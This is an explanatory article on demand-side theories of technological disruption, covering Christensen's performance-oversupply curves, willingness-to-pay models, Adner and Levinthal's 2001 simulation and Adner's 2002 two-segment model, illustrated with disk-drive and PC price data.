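# Demand-side models of when technological disruption occurs

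## How customers can decide whether a technology is displaced

Technological disruption occurs when a rival technology displaces an established one from its main market while still performing worse on the measure customers there value most. The incumbent is the firm selling the established technology, and the entrant is the firm selling the rival. Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School made the idea famous with *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997). He began by studying computer disk drives. Makers of desktop computers switched to 3.5-inch drives while the older 5.25-inch drives still held more data. People have since applied the word "disruption" to almost any upheaval in business. In *Disruptive Innovation*, Christensen, McDonald and colleagues (2018) found 66,773 general-interest articles from 1993 to 2016 that used the vocabulary of disruption, compared with 133 in management journals.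 They complain that many popular writers mean only that a start-up is shaking up an industry.

Disruption in the narrow sense is harder to explain than a better product driving out a worse one, because customers give up some of the performance they care about most while the better product is still on sale. The firm that makes the better product is also often rich, well managed and attentive to its customers.

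### Explanations from the firm and from the customer

Supply-side explanations attribute displacement to the technology or the firm behind it. Richard Foster argued in 1986 that technologies follow an S-curve, in which improvement is hard at first, then becomes easier, and finally levels off, leaving an incumbent with an exhausted technology vulnerable to competitors. Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark (1990) pointed to inertia. A firm's procedures embody its knowledge of how a product's parts fit together, and that knowledge stops being useful when a new design connects the parts differently. Economists add that incumbents fear cannibalisation, because their new products may replace sales of their old ones, while entrants have no old sales to lose.

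These explanations may all be true, but they do not explain why the incumbent's customers would want a new technology while it is still worse than the old one. Exhaustion explains how a new technology overtakes an old one, which is ordinary progress. Inertia and cannibalisation explain why the incumbent does not offer the new technology itself.

Christensen had a further reason to doubt supply-side explanations. In a passage quoted in Danneels's *Disruptive Technology Reconsidered* (2004), he and Joseph Bower reported that established firms had often led their industries into technologies that made their own skills obsolete, at great cost, when existing customers needed the result. Entrants took the lead when an innovation offered a mix of features that those customers had not asked for. If that is right, who wants a product matters more than how hard it is to engineer. However, most of the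 support comes from detailed histories of single industries, and Danneels warns that nobody had shown how far such findings apply to other industries.

Demand-side explanations start from what customers want, how much they differ from one another, and what they will pay. The economist Joshua Gans (2016) uses the label a little differently, for cases in which a successful firm concentrates on its main customers and underrates an entrant serving a niche. His version depends on the firm making a mistake, whereas in the formal models disruption can happen even when firms pursue profit sensibly.

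### Christensen's two curves

Christensen's account draws on both sides. It starts with a product that mainstream customers would reject because it falls short on their main measure. But the product may be smaller, cheaper, sturdier or more convenient, and some fringe group wants that. Sales to this group give the entrant a foothold, which can be at the bottom of an existing market or among people who had been buying nothing. Minimills, for example, were small steelworks that entered at the bottom of the steel market with cheap reinforcing bar. Sony reached new buyers in the 1950s by selling transistor radios to teenagers, while RCA and other incumbents put transistors into the markets they already served with vacuum tubes.

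Christensen draws two kinds of curve on one diagram, with time along the bottom and performance up the side. One kind shows the performance that firms supply, and the other shows the performance that customers demand, meaning the amount they can use. In the industries he studied, engineers improved their products faster than customers' needs grew. An incumbent that keeps improving its product therefore eventually offers more performance than its customers can use, which Christensen calls performance oversupply. In his chapter *Performance Provided, Market Demand, and the Product Life Cycle*, he says this allows a disruptive technology to enter an established market from below. The entrant's product starts at a lower level of performance but also improves, and disruption occurs when its curve crosses the curve of mainstream demand.

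Some invented numbers show the timing. Suppose mainstream customers need 100 units of performance today and 5 more each year. The incumbent supplies 100, the entrant 60, and both gain 15 a year. The entrant closes a gap of 40 at a net rate of 10 a year:

(100 − 60) / (15 − 5) = 4 years.

By then the requirement and the entrant's performance are both at 120, and the incumbent's performance is at 160. If the entrant had gained only 5 a year, it would never have met the requirement. Christensen and colleagues use such differences in slope to explain why disk-drive makers lost their lead every few years, why the same process took decades in steel and discount retailing, and why cheap hotel chains have historically struggled to challenge the Four Seasons.

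In Christensen's account, incumbent managers fund projects that promise high margins from large groups of known customers, and the entrant's market offers neither. When the entrant moves upmarket, the incumbent finds it more profitable to retreat to its most demanding customers than to fight for the rest. On this view, good management causes the incumbent's failure. In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh dispute how well Christensen's cases fit his theory.

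### The missing theory of demand

At the crossing point in the example, the entrant's product is good enough, but the curves don't show why a customer would choose its 120 units of performance over the incumbent's 160. Christensen argues that once performance is sufficient, customers start comparing products on something else. In disk drives, when capacity exceeded what a group of customers required, physical size became a reason to choose one drive over another. This is plausible, but it requires customers to care about size and to place almost no value on the extra 40 units. It also depends on the two products' prices, and the diagram includes none of this information.

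Christensen's model also allows only one measure of performance at a time. Danneels lists well over a dozen for cars, from acceleration and towing capacity to theft risk, which buyers trade off against one another. He also objects that Christensen never gave clear criteria for calling a technology disruptive. The DVD had better pictures than the videocassette from the start, so its success was not a disruption in the strict sense. Christensen's cases are also all successes, which leaves out technologies like the Iridium satellite telephone system that looked potentially disruptive but failed.

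The strategy scholar Ron Adner addressed this gap in 2002. Every disruptive technology starts out inferior, but so does every bad technology that stays in its niche or disappears. Without a theory of what mainstream customers will accept and why, nobody can tell which kind a new technology is until those customers have adopted or rejected it.

Christensen and his colleagues reply that the theory does predict. In a 2004 book, he and his co-authors forecast developments in six industries and, by their own count, got four right. Michael Raynor later reported a test on 48 ventures that Intel had launched internally. Researchers who did not know the outcomes read the business plans. They forecast success if the innovation was sustaining (an improvement of the kind existing customers already valued) and Intel was an incumbent in the target market, or if the innovation was disruptive and Intel had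 set up an autonomous unit for it. Their forecasts were more accurate than chance, and the difference was statistically significant. Students also got better at picking survivors after a short course in the theory. Christensen and colleagues concede that the student sample was small and that survival is a crude measure of market leadership. The second limitation matters more here because a venture can survive for years in its niche without taking the main market.

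### Willingness to pay

Demand-side models replace the single line of "performance demanded" with willingness to pay, the highest price at which a customer would still buy a given product. Willingness to pay measures how much acceleration, styling and theft risk matter to the customer in the same unit, money.

*A New Approach to Consumer Theory* (Lancaster 1976, a reprint of a 1966 paper) provides a way to get from a list of a product's features to its value in money. It treats goods as bundles of characteristics in fixed proportions, and people want goods for the characteristics they provide. The fixed proportions matter for disruption because a buyer cannot combine the capacity of one disk drive with the lightness of another, so choosing the light drive means accepting its smaller capacity. Customers who weigh the characteristics in the same way form a segment, and the same drive can be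 worth a great deal to one segment and little to another.

A customer's functional threshold is the minimum performance below which they will not take a product at any price. For example, a drive too small to hold the operating system is useless to a desktop computer owner, however light it is. An entrant whose product falls below the threshold for a segment cannot win sales there.

Above the threshold, the choice between two products comes down to one comparison. Schmutzler (2025), in *Hotelling Meets Shaked and Sutton*, writes it for products A and B, with *v* for a customer's willingness to pay and *p* for the price. A customer who buys one of the two chooses A when

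*v*(A) − *v*(B) > *p*(A) − *p*(B).

A customer prefers the incumbent's product if the extra amount they would pay for it is greater than the difference in price. Suppose a customer would pay up to $500 for the incumbent's product and up to $460 for the entrant's, and the prices are $400 and $300. The customer would gain $100 in value over price from the incumbent's product and $160 from the entrant's, so they buy the entrant's even though they think it is worse. This can happen without anyone making a mistake and without the entrant's product having a special feature.

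The sign of the left side distinguishes two kinds of market. In a vertically differentiated market, all customers would choose the same product at equal prices, so the other product sells only if it is cheaper. In a horizontally differentiated market, customers disagree about which product is better, so each product would attract some buyers at equal prices. Customers tend to agree about durability and disagree about style, and most products have some attributes of each kind. In a version of the model where each product's value is the sum of an objective and a subjective part, Schmutzler shows that a large enough objective advantage makes a market vertical even though tastes still differ. The type of market can therefore change as products improve. For example, a lagging firm in a vertical market may invest until some customers would choose its product at equal prices.

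A model of disruption therefore has to explain why the incumbent's quality lead becomes worth less to mainstream customers over time. In the standard textbook model of vertical differentiation, which goes back to Avner Shaked and John Sutton (1982), a customer of type *θ* values a product of quality *s* at *θ* times *s*. Each further unit of quality is worth as much as the one before, so a lead of 40 units never loses its value. An incumbent with such customers could still lose to a cheaper rival, but not because its own product had become too good.

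### Diminishing utility and saturation

Real customers seldom value every improvement equally. With diminishing marginal utility, each further unit of performance adds less value than the one before. Saturation is a stronger condition, in which further performance adds almost nothing to what the customer will pay. Writers on disruption easily confuse the two, and the difference can decide whether an incumbent survives.

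Suppose an architect and a shopkeeper are each buying a computer. Neither will buy one with less than 10 units of performance. The architect can make larger drawings on a more powerful computer, so each doubling of performance is worth another $100 to them. The shopkeeper only keeps accounts, so extra performance is worth less to them.

| Performance | Architect would pay | Shopkeeper would pay |
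|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100 | $100 |
| 20 | $200 | $200 |
| 40 | $300 | $290 |
| 80 | $400 | $299 |
| 160 | $500 | $300 |

The architect and the shopkeeper both have diminishing marginal utility. Between 10 and 20 units, one more unit is worth $10 to each of them. Between 80 and 160 units, one more is worth $1.25 to the architect and about one cent to the shopkeeper, so only the shopkeeper is saturated.

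Now suppose the incumbent's machine always has twice the performance of the entrant's and always costs $50 more. When the two machines perform at 20 and 10 units, both customers would pay $100 extra for the better one, so they buy it. At 80 and 40 units, the architect would still pay $100 extra and buys from the incumbent, but the shopkeeper would now pay only $9 extra and buys from the entrant. The architect keeps buying from the incumbent however far performance rises, as long as the twofold lead and the $50 price gap hold.

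The result changes if the incumbent's lead stays at 10 units instead of doubling with everything else. At 20 units against 10, the lead is worth $100 to the architect. At 40 against 30, it is worth about $42, which is less than the price gap, so the architect leaves too. Diminishing marginal utility can therefore be enough for displacement, but only when the incumbent's lead grows too slowly to make up for it. If customers are saturated, the lead loses its value whether or not it grows.

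Whether marginal utility diminishes depends on the unit used to measure performance. If performance is measured in doublings, the architect's marginal utility does not diminish. Evidence that customers value each extra unit less than the last is therefore of little use for predicting their future spending without evidence of how fast performance is improving in those units.

Christensen's performance oversupply corresponds to the shopkeeper's case, but in his model the performance that customers demand rises over time, so a customer who is saturated today may not stay saturated. If the shopkeeper starts editing videos for the shop's website, the 160-unit machine has a new use, and the incumbent can again charge for its lead in performance.

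## Buyers whose requirements have been met: Adner and Levinthal's 2001 model

When customers like the shopkeeper stop paying for extra performance, the incumbent has a problem even if no rival technology exists. It can spend heavily on a better product and then be unable to charge more for it. In 2001, a year before Adner published his model of disruption, Adner and Levinthal, in *Demand Heterogeneity and Technology Evolution*, simulated a market that ends up in this position. It has one technology, one dimension of performance and two competing firms. (Daniel Levinthal is a management scholar at the Wharton School.)

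The simulation addresses an older puzzle about what firms choose to improve as a technology ages. In the standard account of a technology's life cycle, firms first improve the product, then find cheaper ways to make it, and then innovation of both kinds slows. The usual explanations come from the supply side. One is that firms invest in specialised machinery once the industry has settled on a dominant design. Another, from the economist Steven Klepper, is that a cheaper production process is worth more to a firm with a larger output. Neither explains why makers of computers and consumer electronics keep improving mature products. Klepper conceded that patent counts for 46 product classes did not show the expected decline.

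### What a customer will pay

Two numbers describe each customer. *F*0 is the functional threshold, and *P*0 is the most the customer would pay for a product that only just meets it. If the product's performance is *F*, its benefit to the customer is

*B* = *F* − *F*0 + 1 when *F* is at least *F*0, and 0 otherwise.

Because of the added 1, a barely adequate product has a benefit of 1 instead of zero. The customer's utility also depends on the price *P*:

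*U* = *B*^*a* × (1/*P*)^(1−*a*), with *a* between 0 and 1.

The number *a* sets how heavily performance counts against price. A customer refuses any product whose utility falls below a personal minimum, since they could spend the money on something else. A barely adequate product at price *P*0 gives exactly that minimum. To find what the customer would pay for a better product, set its utility equal to the same minimum and solve for the price:

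*B*^*a* × (1/*P*)^(1−*a*) = (1/*P*0)^(1−*a*), so *P* = *P*0 × *B*^(*a*/(1−*a*)).

Adner and Levinthal use *a* = 0.2 in the runs they present. The exponent is then 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so willingness to pay grows with the fourth root of the benefit. For a customer whose *P*0 is $1,000, the formula gives these values:

| Benefit *B* | Customer would pay | Value of one more unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $189 |
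| 2 | $1,189 | $127 |
| 4 | $1,414 | $81 |
| 8 | $1,682 | $50 |
| 16 | $2,000 | $31 |
| 81 | $3,000 | $9 |
| 256 | $4,000 | $4 |

In Adner and Levinthal's model, a sixteenfold increase in benefit only doubles the price a customer will pay. They call customers far above their threshold "technologically satisfied". These customers still choose the better of two products at the same price, but they will pay very little extra for it.

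Utility rises at a diminishing rate for every *a* between 0 and 1, but willingness to pay does so only when *a* is below 0.5. At 0.5, the exponent is 1 and each unit of performance adds the same amount to the price a customer will pay. Above 0.5, each unit adds more than the last. Adner and Levinthal checked their results for values between 0 and 0.5, which varied how quickly customers' willingness to pay for further improvement declines, but they did not test customers for whom it stays constant or rises.

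The simulation draws *F*0 and *P*0 independently, so an undemanding customer may still be willing to pay a lot. Purchases by such customers can sustain a technology while it is still crude. The first buyers of xerographic copiers were firms that made master plates for offset printing. They could use the machine for one specialised job when ordinary offices still found it too complex and unreliable. Customers with the same threshold can also differ in what they will pay. A skilled programmer gets more out of a computer than a novice, and a firm that already owns a substitute will pay only for the improvement over it.

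### How the market develops

The simulated market has 100 customers, with thresholds spread evenly from 1 to 20 and values of *P*0 from 1 to 7. The two firms start with identical products. In each of 100 periods, a firm can choose product innovation, which adds 1 unit of performance and raises unit cost by 0.2, or process innovation, which cuts unit cost by 5%. It can also split its effort between them in one of three proportions, or do nothing. Each customer then buys whichever acceptable product gives them the most utility, or buys nothing.

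Firms look only one step ahead. They correctly predict how customers would react to each version they could make next, and they pick the most profitable one. They compare their next product with the one their rival sells now, ignoring what the rival may be about to launch. In the runs that Adner and Levinthal present, firms charge their cost plus 20%, but the pattern of innovation was the same when firms set the most profitable price instead. Adner and Levinthal also repeated the simulation 50 times with newly drawn customers, and the pattern held, although the phases varied in length.

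A product based on a technology that is new to the world starts with a performance of 2 and a cost of 4. At most about ten of the 100 customers would accept it at any price, so firms improve performance first, which raises the cost and therefore the price. Early cars were in this position because a car that breaks down every fifteen miles cannot replace a horse, however little it costs. Adner and Levinthal call this phase attribute equalisation. It ends when a further improvement would lose more revenue by raising the price than it would gain by attracting more demanding customers.

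By then many people, including some early buyers who left as the price rose, find the product good enough but too expensive. Firms therefore turn to process innovation and the price falls. In the run that Adner and Levinthal chose as representative, this market expansion lasts from period 12 to 33. It ends when another price cut would cost firms more on existing sales than they would earn from new ones.

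The third phase, demand maturity, lasts for the rest of the run. Performance keeps rising steadily while the price hardly changes.

The order of events is different when firms adapt an advanced technology from another field. Here the product starts with a performance of 15 and a cost of 10. It is good enough for about three quarters of the customers, but only a handful would pay the price of 12. Firms work on cost from the beginning, the first two phases merge, and the mature phase begins in period 23. GPS, the satellite navigation system, had a similar history. Government agencies paid thousands of dollars for a system that was already precise, and commercial sales began only when the price fell to about $500. In this model, product innovation comes before process innovation only when the product starts out too crude for most customers.

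### Why firms keep improving the product

The published parameters show why maturity involves both kinds of innovation. A product innovation raises cost by 0.2 and therefore raises the price by 0.24. For a customer in the middle of the range, with a *P*0 of 4, once the product is 6 units above their threshold, the next unit is worth only 0.22, which is less than the price increase. Firms settle on a mixture because only improving performance would gradually price such customers out, and only cutting costs would end up lowering the price for customers who would have bought anyway. If half the effort produces half of each improvement, an even split keeps the unit cost steady at 4, because a 5% saving on 4 equals the 0.2 that a product innovation adds.

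In Adner and Levinthal's model, competition keeps firms improving their products after buyers' requirements have been met. At equal prices, every customer chooses the better product, even if they would pay hardly anything extra for the improvement. Each firm therefore expects to win sales by improving on its rival's current model. Because both firms do this, neither stays ahead for long, and customers receive what Adner and Levinthal call "luxurious bargains". When they removed the second firm, the remaining monopolist stopped innovating altogether in period 50.

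The result relies on customers who respond to every small difference. In the simulation, everyone who would consider either of two equally priced products prefers one with 101 units of performance to one with 100. Real purchases also depend on brand, habit and chance. Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, describe a widely used family of models in which customers vary in this way and each improvement in quality matters less to them than the last. In these models, the market share a firm gains from another improvement shrinks towards zero, whatever its competitors do, and innovation eventually stops unless customers' alternatives to buying improve. Competition can therefore keep firms improving products for satisfied customers only if tiny advantages still decide who gets the sale.

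The model's finding about monopolists is even less certain. Goettler and Gordon fitted their own model to data from 1993 to 2004 on the processor makers Intel and AMD. They estimate that Intel would have innovated 4.2% faster without AMD, although 50% higher prices would have left consumers $12 billion a year worse off. Processors last for years, and 82% of PC purchases in 2004 were replacements, so a monopolist would still have had to improve on the processors it had already sold. In Adner and Levinthal's simulation, all 100 customers consider buying again every period, whatever they already own, so the monopolist can keep selling them the same product. When Goettler and Gordon ignored durability in their model, competition made innovation faster instead. This suggests that Adner and Levinthal's monopolist stagnates because of the assumption about repeat purchases, and would not do so in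 a market for long-lasting goods.

Adner and Levinthal recognise how much this assumption matters, noting that if a fixed group of customers each bought only once, innovation would end when everyone had bought. They suggest that the assumption fits a durable product with a steady supply of new households, or a perishable one with the same buyers returning. But owners of durable goods also choose when to replace them, and the 2001 model doesn't let customers delay a purchase or bring it forward. In its forecast *PC Market Enters Volatile Territory as Memory Shortage Persists Through 2027* (2026), the market research firm IDC says PC shipments grew 3% in the first quarter of 2026 largely because buyers hurried to purchase before prices rose. IDC expected shipments in the fourth quarter to be 20% lower than a year earlier.

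### The price histories of computers and video recorders

Adner and Levinthal cite two price histories as evidence for the maturity phase. Computing power more than quadrupled between 1992 and 1996, while the average PC price stayed around $2,000. Video recorder prices were fairly stable from 1990 to 1997, although manufacturers added features every year. These histories illustrate the theory more than they test it, since the simulation's parameters do not come from either market.

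A separate dataset shows a shorter and less even plateau for desktop computers. Berndt, Dulberger and Rappaport (2000), in *Price and Quality of Desktop and Mobile Personal Computers*, collected prices and specifications for 9,042 models sold between 1976 and 1999. Their yearly averages include the following:

| Year | Desktop price | Desktop speed (MHz) | Portable price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | $3,399 | 29 | $3,295 |
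| 1993 | $2,527 | 34 | $3,303 |
| 1994 | $2,031 | 53 | $3,072 |
| 1995 | $2,150 | 78 | $3,317 |
| 1996 | $2,593 | 141 | $4,107 |
| 1997 | $1,985 | 184 | $3,490 |
| 1998 | $1,466 | 337 | $3,176 |
| 1999 | $1,255 | 414 | $2,753 |

Desktop prices fluctuated between about $2,000 and $2,600 from 1993 to 1996 and then halved in three years. Portable computers fit the theory better. They cost about the same in 1998 as in 1992, while their average speed rose from 23 to 258 MHz. The figures are based on manufacturers' list prices and count every model equally regardless of sales, so they are only a rough guide to what customers paid. Part of the drop after 1992 may also reflect the big brands' decision that year to cut their list prices to what shops were already charging.

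Over a longer period, the plateau looks more like a pause. Shape of Code's *How has the price of a computer changed over time?* (2025), a post on a software researcher's blog, describes a later version of the data in which average prices rose until 1991 and then fell, ending in 2002 close to their 1976 level. This resembles the first two phases of the simulation. On this reading, the market was still expanding when Adner and Levinthal thought it had matured.

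Adner and Levinthal knew of the problem, because computers costing less than $1,000 appeared in 1997, before they published. They argue that the Internet gave people a new use for a computer that required less performance than earlier uses. It also attracted more price-sensitive customers, such as households buying a second machine and people on lower incomes buying their first. In the model's terms, the population of customers changed. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after the event, and the theory is hard to refute if any change in prices can be attributed to new customers. Adner and Levinthal add that the cheap machines then improved and started to replace expensive ones, a kind of competition that Adner took up in his 2002 model.

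Thresholds can also rise, although the simulation holds them fixed. New software such as Windows 95 needed more powerful hardware, so computers that had been good enough became barely adequate. Palm-sized video cameras likewise made the ten-pound, shoulder-carried models barely adequate. A firm that can raise its customers' requirements in this way can postpone maturity. Feenstra and Knittel suggest that changing software is also a reason why standard methods of adjusting for quality may overstate how far computer prices have fallen.

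A more basic difficulty is that prices can stay stable even when buyers' requirements have not been met. Goettler and Gordon found no lasting trend in average processor prices between 1993 and 2004, even though performance doubled about every seven quarters. In their model, buyers value each doubling of speed as much as the one before. The price a firm can charge depends on how its new chip compares with the rival's chip and with the chips people already own, all of which keep improving. In the data, Intel's prices tended to be higher when its chips were further ahead of the ones in use, with a correlation of 0.69. Flat prices alongside rising performance are therefore consistent with both accounts, so the two histories do not distinguish between them. Olbina's 2021 master's thesis on graphics cards, *Technology cycles in the computer peripherals sector*, still described Adner and Levinthal's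 theory as empirically untested in the management literature.

### Units of performance

Testing the formula on real products requires a unit of performance, and the answer can depend on which unit is chosen. Suppose a customer's threshold is 29 MHz, the average desktop speed in 1992, and the customer is offered the 1999 average of 414 MHz. In megahertz, the benefit is 414 − 29 + 1 = 386, and the customer would pay 4.4 times *P*0. In gigahertz, the same speeds give a benefit of only 1.385, and the customer would pay 8% more than *P*0. If the unit is a doubling of speed, the benefit is about 4.8 and the customer would pay 48% more than *P*0.

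In the simulation, one unit is the gain from one product innovation. Real engineers do not always advance by equal steps. Adner and Levinthal introduce their model with Moore's law, under which performance doubles at regular intervals, but each innovation in the simulation adds the same fixed amount. That choice helps to produce maturity. If each innovation instead raised a customer's benefit by 10% and still added 0.24 to the price, it would raise willingness to pay by 2.4% every time. For the customer with a *P*0 of 4, that is worth 0.19 when the benefit is 16, which is less than the price increase, but 0.29 when the benefit reaches 81, which is more. This customer would become more willing to pay for innovations as the technology advanced.

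The earlier table shows the same reversal. Each extra unit is worth less than the one before, but the four doublings from 1 to 16 add increasing amounts ($189, $225, $268 and $318). In a footnote, Adner and Levinthal note that taking logarithms of benefit and price gives their utility function the form of the textbook model of vertical differentiation, in which every unit of quality is worth the same.

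Market prices help in choosing the unit, but they do not point to a single exponent like 0.25. Berndt and colleagues related percentage differences in price to percentage differences in each feature, because that form had fit best in earlier tests. Their estimates imply that in the late 1990s, a desktop with twice the processor speed was priced about 65% higher. One with twice the memory was priced about 15% higher, compared with about 61% in the early 1980s. Customers may have nearly had enough memory while still wanting more speed. However, Berndt and colleagues warn that such estimates reflect producers' costs and competition as well as what buyers value, so the fall in the premium for memory may only mean that memory became cheap.

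Under the formula, when a customer like the architect chooses between two acceptable products, the ratio of the products' benefits determines how much cheaper the inferior one must be. If the incumbent's product always provides twice the benefit of the entrant's, the entrant's must be at least 16% cheaper. If the incumbent's lead stays at 10 units, the necessary discount falls from 16% when the benefits are 20 and 10 to just over 2% when they are 110 and 100.

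In the model, willingness to pay rises more and more slowly but never reaches a ceiling, so these customers are never strictly saturated. In *A Demand-Based Perspective on Technology Life Cycles*, Adner (2004) later proposed a "demand S curve" to accompany the S-curve of technological progress. An S-curve levels off at the top, as the shopkeeper's willingness to pay does at $300.

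## Two groups of customers with different priorities: Adner's 2002 model

In Adner and Levinthal's 2001 model, all customers agree on which of two products performs better, so none would choose the weaker one at the same price, but many real entrants start with customers who would choose it. In *When Are Technologies Disruptive?* (2002), Adner therefore gave products a second feature and divided customers into two segments that weigh the features differently. He kept the earlier formula for willingness to pay.

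The simulated market has 250 customers, half in segment A and half in segment B. Suppose the product is a disk drive and its two features are capacity, *x*, and compactness, *y*. Segment A gives capacity a weight of *g*A, between 0 and 1, and gives compactness the remaining weight. For a customer in segment A, the drive's performance is

*x*^(*g*A) × *y*^(1 − *g*A).

Segment B uses the same formula with its own weight, *g*B. A drive with 16 units of each feature has a performance of 16 for everyone. A drive with 64 units of capacity and 4 of compactness also has a performance of 16 for a segment that weighs the features equally, because the square root of 64 × 4 is 16. For a segment that puts a weight of 0.9 on capacity, the same drive has a performance of about 48. A drive that lacks one feature is worthless to anyone who gives that feature any weight.

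### Overlap and symmetry

Adner describes how the two segments' priorities are related with two numbers:

overlap = 1 − |*g*A − *g*B|

symmetry = |0.5 − *g*A| − |0.5 − *g*B|.

Preference overlap is 1 when the segments have the same weights and 0 when each cares only about a different feature. Preference symmetry compares how one-sided the segments are. Despite its name, it is zero when preferences are symmetric and moves away from zero as they become less so. A positive value means segment A is the more one-sided.

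The overlap limits how far the symmetry value can be from zero. Segments with nearly identical weights must also be about equally one-sided, so this distance is at most 1 minus the overlap. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give an overlap of 0.6 and a symmetry of 0. Weights of 0.9 and 0.5 give the same overlap but a symmetry of 0.4, the largest that this overlap allows.

Asymmetry matters because of how each firm improves its product. Each starts on one segment's value trajectory, the direction of improvement that the segment values most. In Adner's model, the segment's weight on capacity determines the angle of this direction. A weight of 1 gives 0°, which means improving capacity alone, and a weight of 0.5 gives 45°, which means improving both features equally. A weight of 0.9 gives 9°.

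If segment A has a weight of 0.9 and segment B has a weight of 0.5, one unit of progress along B's trajectory adds 0.71 units each of capacity and compactness, which raises performance by 0.71 for both segments. One unit along A's trajectory adds 0.988 units of capacity but only 0.156 of compactness. This raises performance by 0.82 for segment A but only 0.39 (the square root of 0.988 × 0.156) for segment B.

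Segment A therefore gets 86% as much from segment B's technology as from its own, while segment B gets only 56% as much from segment A's. For a product to become acceptable to a customer in segment A with a threshold of 10, it needs about 12 units of progress on A's trajectory or 14 on B's. A customer in segment B with the same threshold needs 14 units on B's trajectory or 25 on A's. Firm B can therefore reach firm A's customers almost as soon as it reaches its own, but firm A takes much longer to reach firm B's.

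The size of this advantage depends on the angles. If all steps have the same length, segment A would gain slightly more from a product that improved at about 18° (0.85 per unit) than at 9° (0.82). Improving at 18° would also give segment B 0.55 per unit instead of 0.39, so firm B would still have an advantage, but a much smaller one. A firm that focuses too narrowly on its customers' favourite feature makes its position more one-sided than their tastes require.

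### Three outcomes

Adner presents three runs of the simulation. The table shows each run's weights and measures, and how much each segment gains from one unit of progress on the other's trajectory, calculated as above.

| Weights (A, B) | Overlap | Symmetry | A gains from B's progress | B gains from A's progress | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 | Isolation |
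| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Convergence |
| 0.9, 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.39 | Disruption |

With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the technologies develop in isolation. Each firm serves its own segment throughout, because progress that one segment values does little for the other. In this case, a firm can safely ignore a rival that is improving quickly, as long as the rival keeps improving in the same direction.

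With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, each firm's progress is almost as useful to the other's customers as to its own. The firms converge and compete directly for both segments, so neither can enter the other's home market while keeping its own protected.

With weights of 0.9 and 0.5, firm B takes over firm A's home segment, but firm A cannot take over firm B's. In a working paper on the model, *A Demand-based View of Technology Competition*, Adner called this outcome "displacement" and said price was critical to it.

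The three runs show why a technology may serve its niche well but never leave it. Success in the niche depends on how well the product suits the customers there. Disruption also requires those customers to want improvements that mainstream customers want. A compact drive for people who also need capacity is therefore a greater threat to desktop drives than one for people who care only about size.

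### How an inferior product wins customers

In the disruption run, some customers in segment A would accept firm B's product from period 6, but none of them buys it until period 23. Christensen's diagram places disruption at the point where the entrant's performance meets mainstream demand. Adner's simulation shows that disruption can come much later, because customers who find both products acceptable still compare them on performance and price.

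The formula for willingness to pay explains the delay. For example, suppose a customer in segment A has a threshold of 10, and the exponent is 0.25, as in the 2001 runs. If firm A's product performs at 20 and firm B's at 10, their benefits are 11 and 1, counting performance at the threshold as 1. Firm B's product would have to be 45% cheaper to win the sale. If both products double their performance, to 40 and 20, the benefits are 31 and 11, and firm B's product needs to be only 23% cheaper, even though firm A's still performs twice as well.

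Now suppose firm A charges $10 and firm B charges $7.50. Firm B's discount is 25%, so the customer buys its product, paying 37.5 cents per unit of performance instead of 25 cents for firm A's. The customer spends less in total and still gets a product that does what they need. Customers in the simulation make this kind of purchase for about 50 periods, because firm B's product offers segment A better performance for the price only from period 74.

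A firm that watches for rivals with a better ratio of price to performance would therefore notice the threat 51 periods after losing its first customer. It would get an earlier warning by watching the total price of an acceptable product.

Firm B also has more to gain from lowering its price, because a cut can attract customers in both segments. Firm A's price cuts can attract customers only in segment A until its product becomes acceptable to segment B.

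Firm A responds by moving upmarket. Its least demanding customers leave first, because they value extra performance least. To win them back, the firm would have to cut its price repeatedly, and each cut would reduce its income from the customers who stayed. Those customers have higher thresholds or are willing to pay more, and they still value improvements. A firm that looks only one step ahead therefore earns more by improving its product, even though this raises the cost and the price. The higher price drives away more customers at the bottom of segment A, which makes the next improvement for those at the top even more attractive.

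Christensen attributes the same retreat to the way managers choose projects. The firms in Adner's model have no middle managers, budget procedures or habits, yet they still retreat, so organisational inertia isn't needed to explain it. In a real company, inertia may still make the retreat faster or harder to reverse.

### Small size or low price in disk drives

The history of 3.5-inch disk drives fits the asymmetric case. Makers of desktop computers mainly wanted capacity. Makers of portable computers, who were early customers of the drive maker Conner Peripherals, wanted capacity in a small drive. Adding capacity to the 3.5-inch drive made it more useful to both groups, but the 5.25-inch drive was too big for a portable however much capacity it had. Adner did not estimate the segments' weights from sales, so 0.9 and 0.5 only illustrate how their tastes may have differed.

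Adner and Christensen agree that desktop buyers could do without the extra capacity, but they disagree about what these buyers wanted instead. Christensen thinks it was small size. By his figures, the average 3.5-inch drive reached the capacity demanded in desktop computers by 1988, when the average 5.25-inch drive exceeded it by nearly 300%. Among drives of 30 to 100 megabytes, the 3.5-inch share of sales rose from less than 1% in 1985 to 17% in 1987 and 60% in 1989. Computer makers paid on average 20% more per megabyte for the smaller drives, even though they were competing fiercely on price. Christensen concludes that they were paying for the smaller size, which let them sell computers that took up less desk space.

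He supports this with a statistical estimate of what the market paid for each feature. In 1986, reducing a drive's volume by one cubic inch added $4.72 to its price. A half-height 5.25-inch drive took up roughly 75 cubic inches and a 3.5-inch drive of the same height roughly 38, so the saving in space was worth about $175. By 1989, the premium had dropped to 6 cents per cubic inch, or about $2 for the same saving. Christensen argues that it fell because manufacturers had by then redesigned their computers around the smaller drive and had no use for further reductions in size.

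Adner argues that desktop buyers wanted a lower unit price, the price of a whole drive. In his price data for 1984 to 1990, the average 3.5-inch drive cost less than the average 5.25-inch drive but more per megabyte. A buyer who needs 40 megabytes gains little from another 120, so price per megabyte is the wrong comparison. The model predicts that the invader will have a worse ratio of price to performance, here price per megabyte, for a long time while it is already taking customers.

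Christensen's own figures are consistent with this. A drive that costs 20% more per megabyte than another is still cheaper overall if it has less than five sixths of the other's capacity. In 1988, the average 5.25-inch drive had nearly four times the capacity of the average 3.5-inch drive, so it would have cost about three times as much. This estimate is rough because his average for 5.25-inch drives may include models that few desktop makers would have considered.

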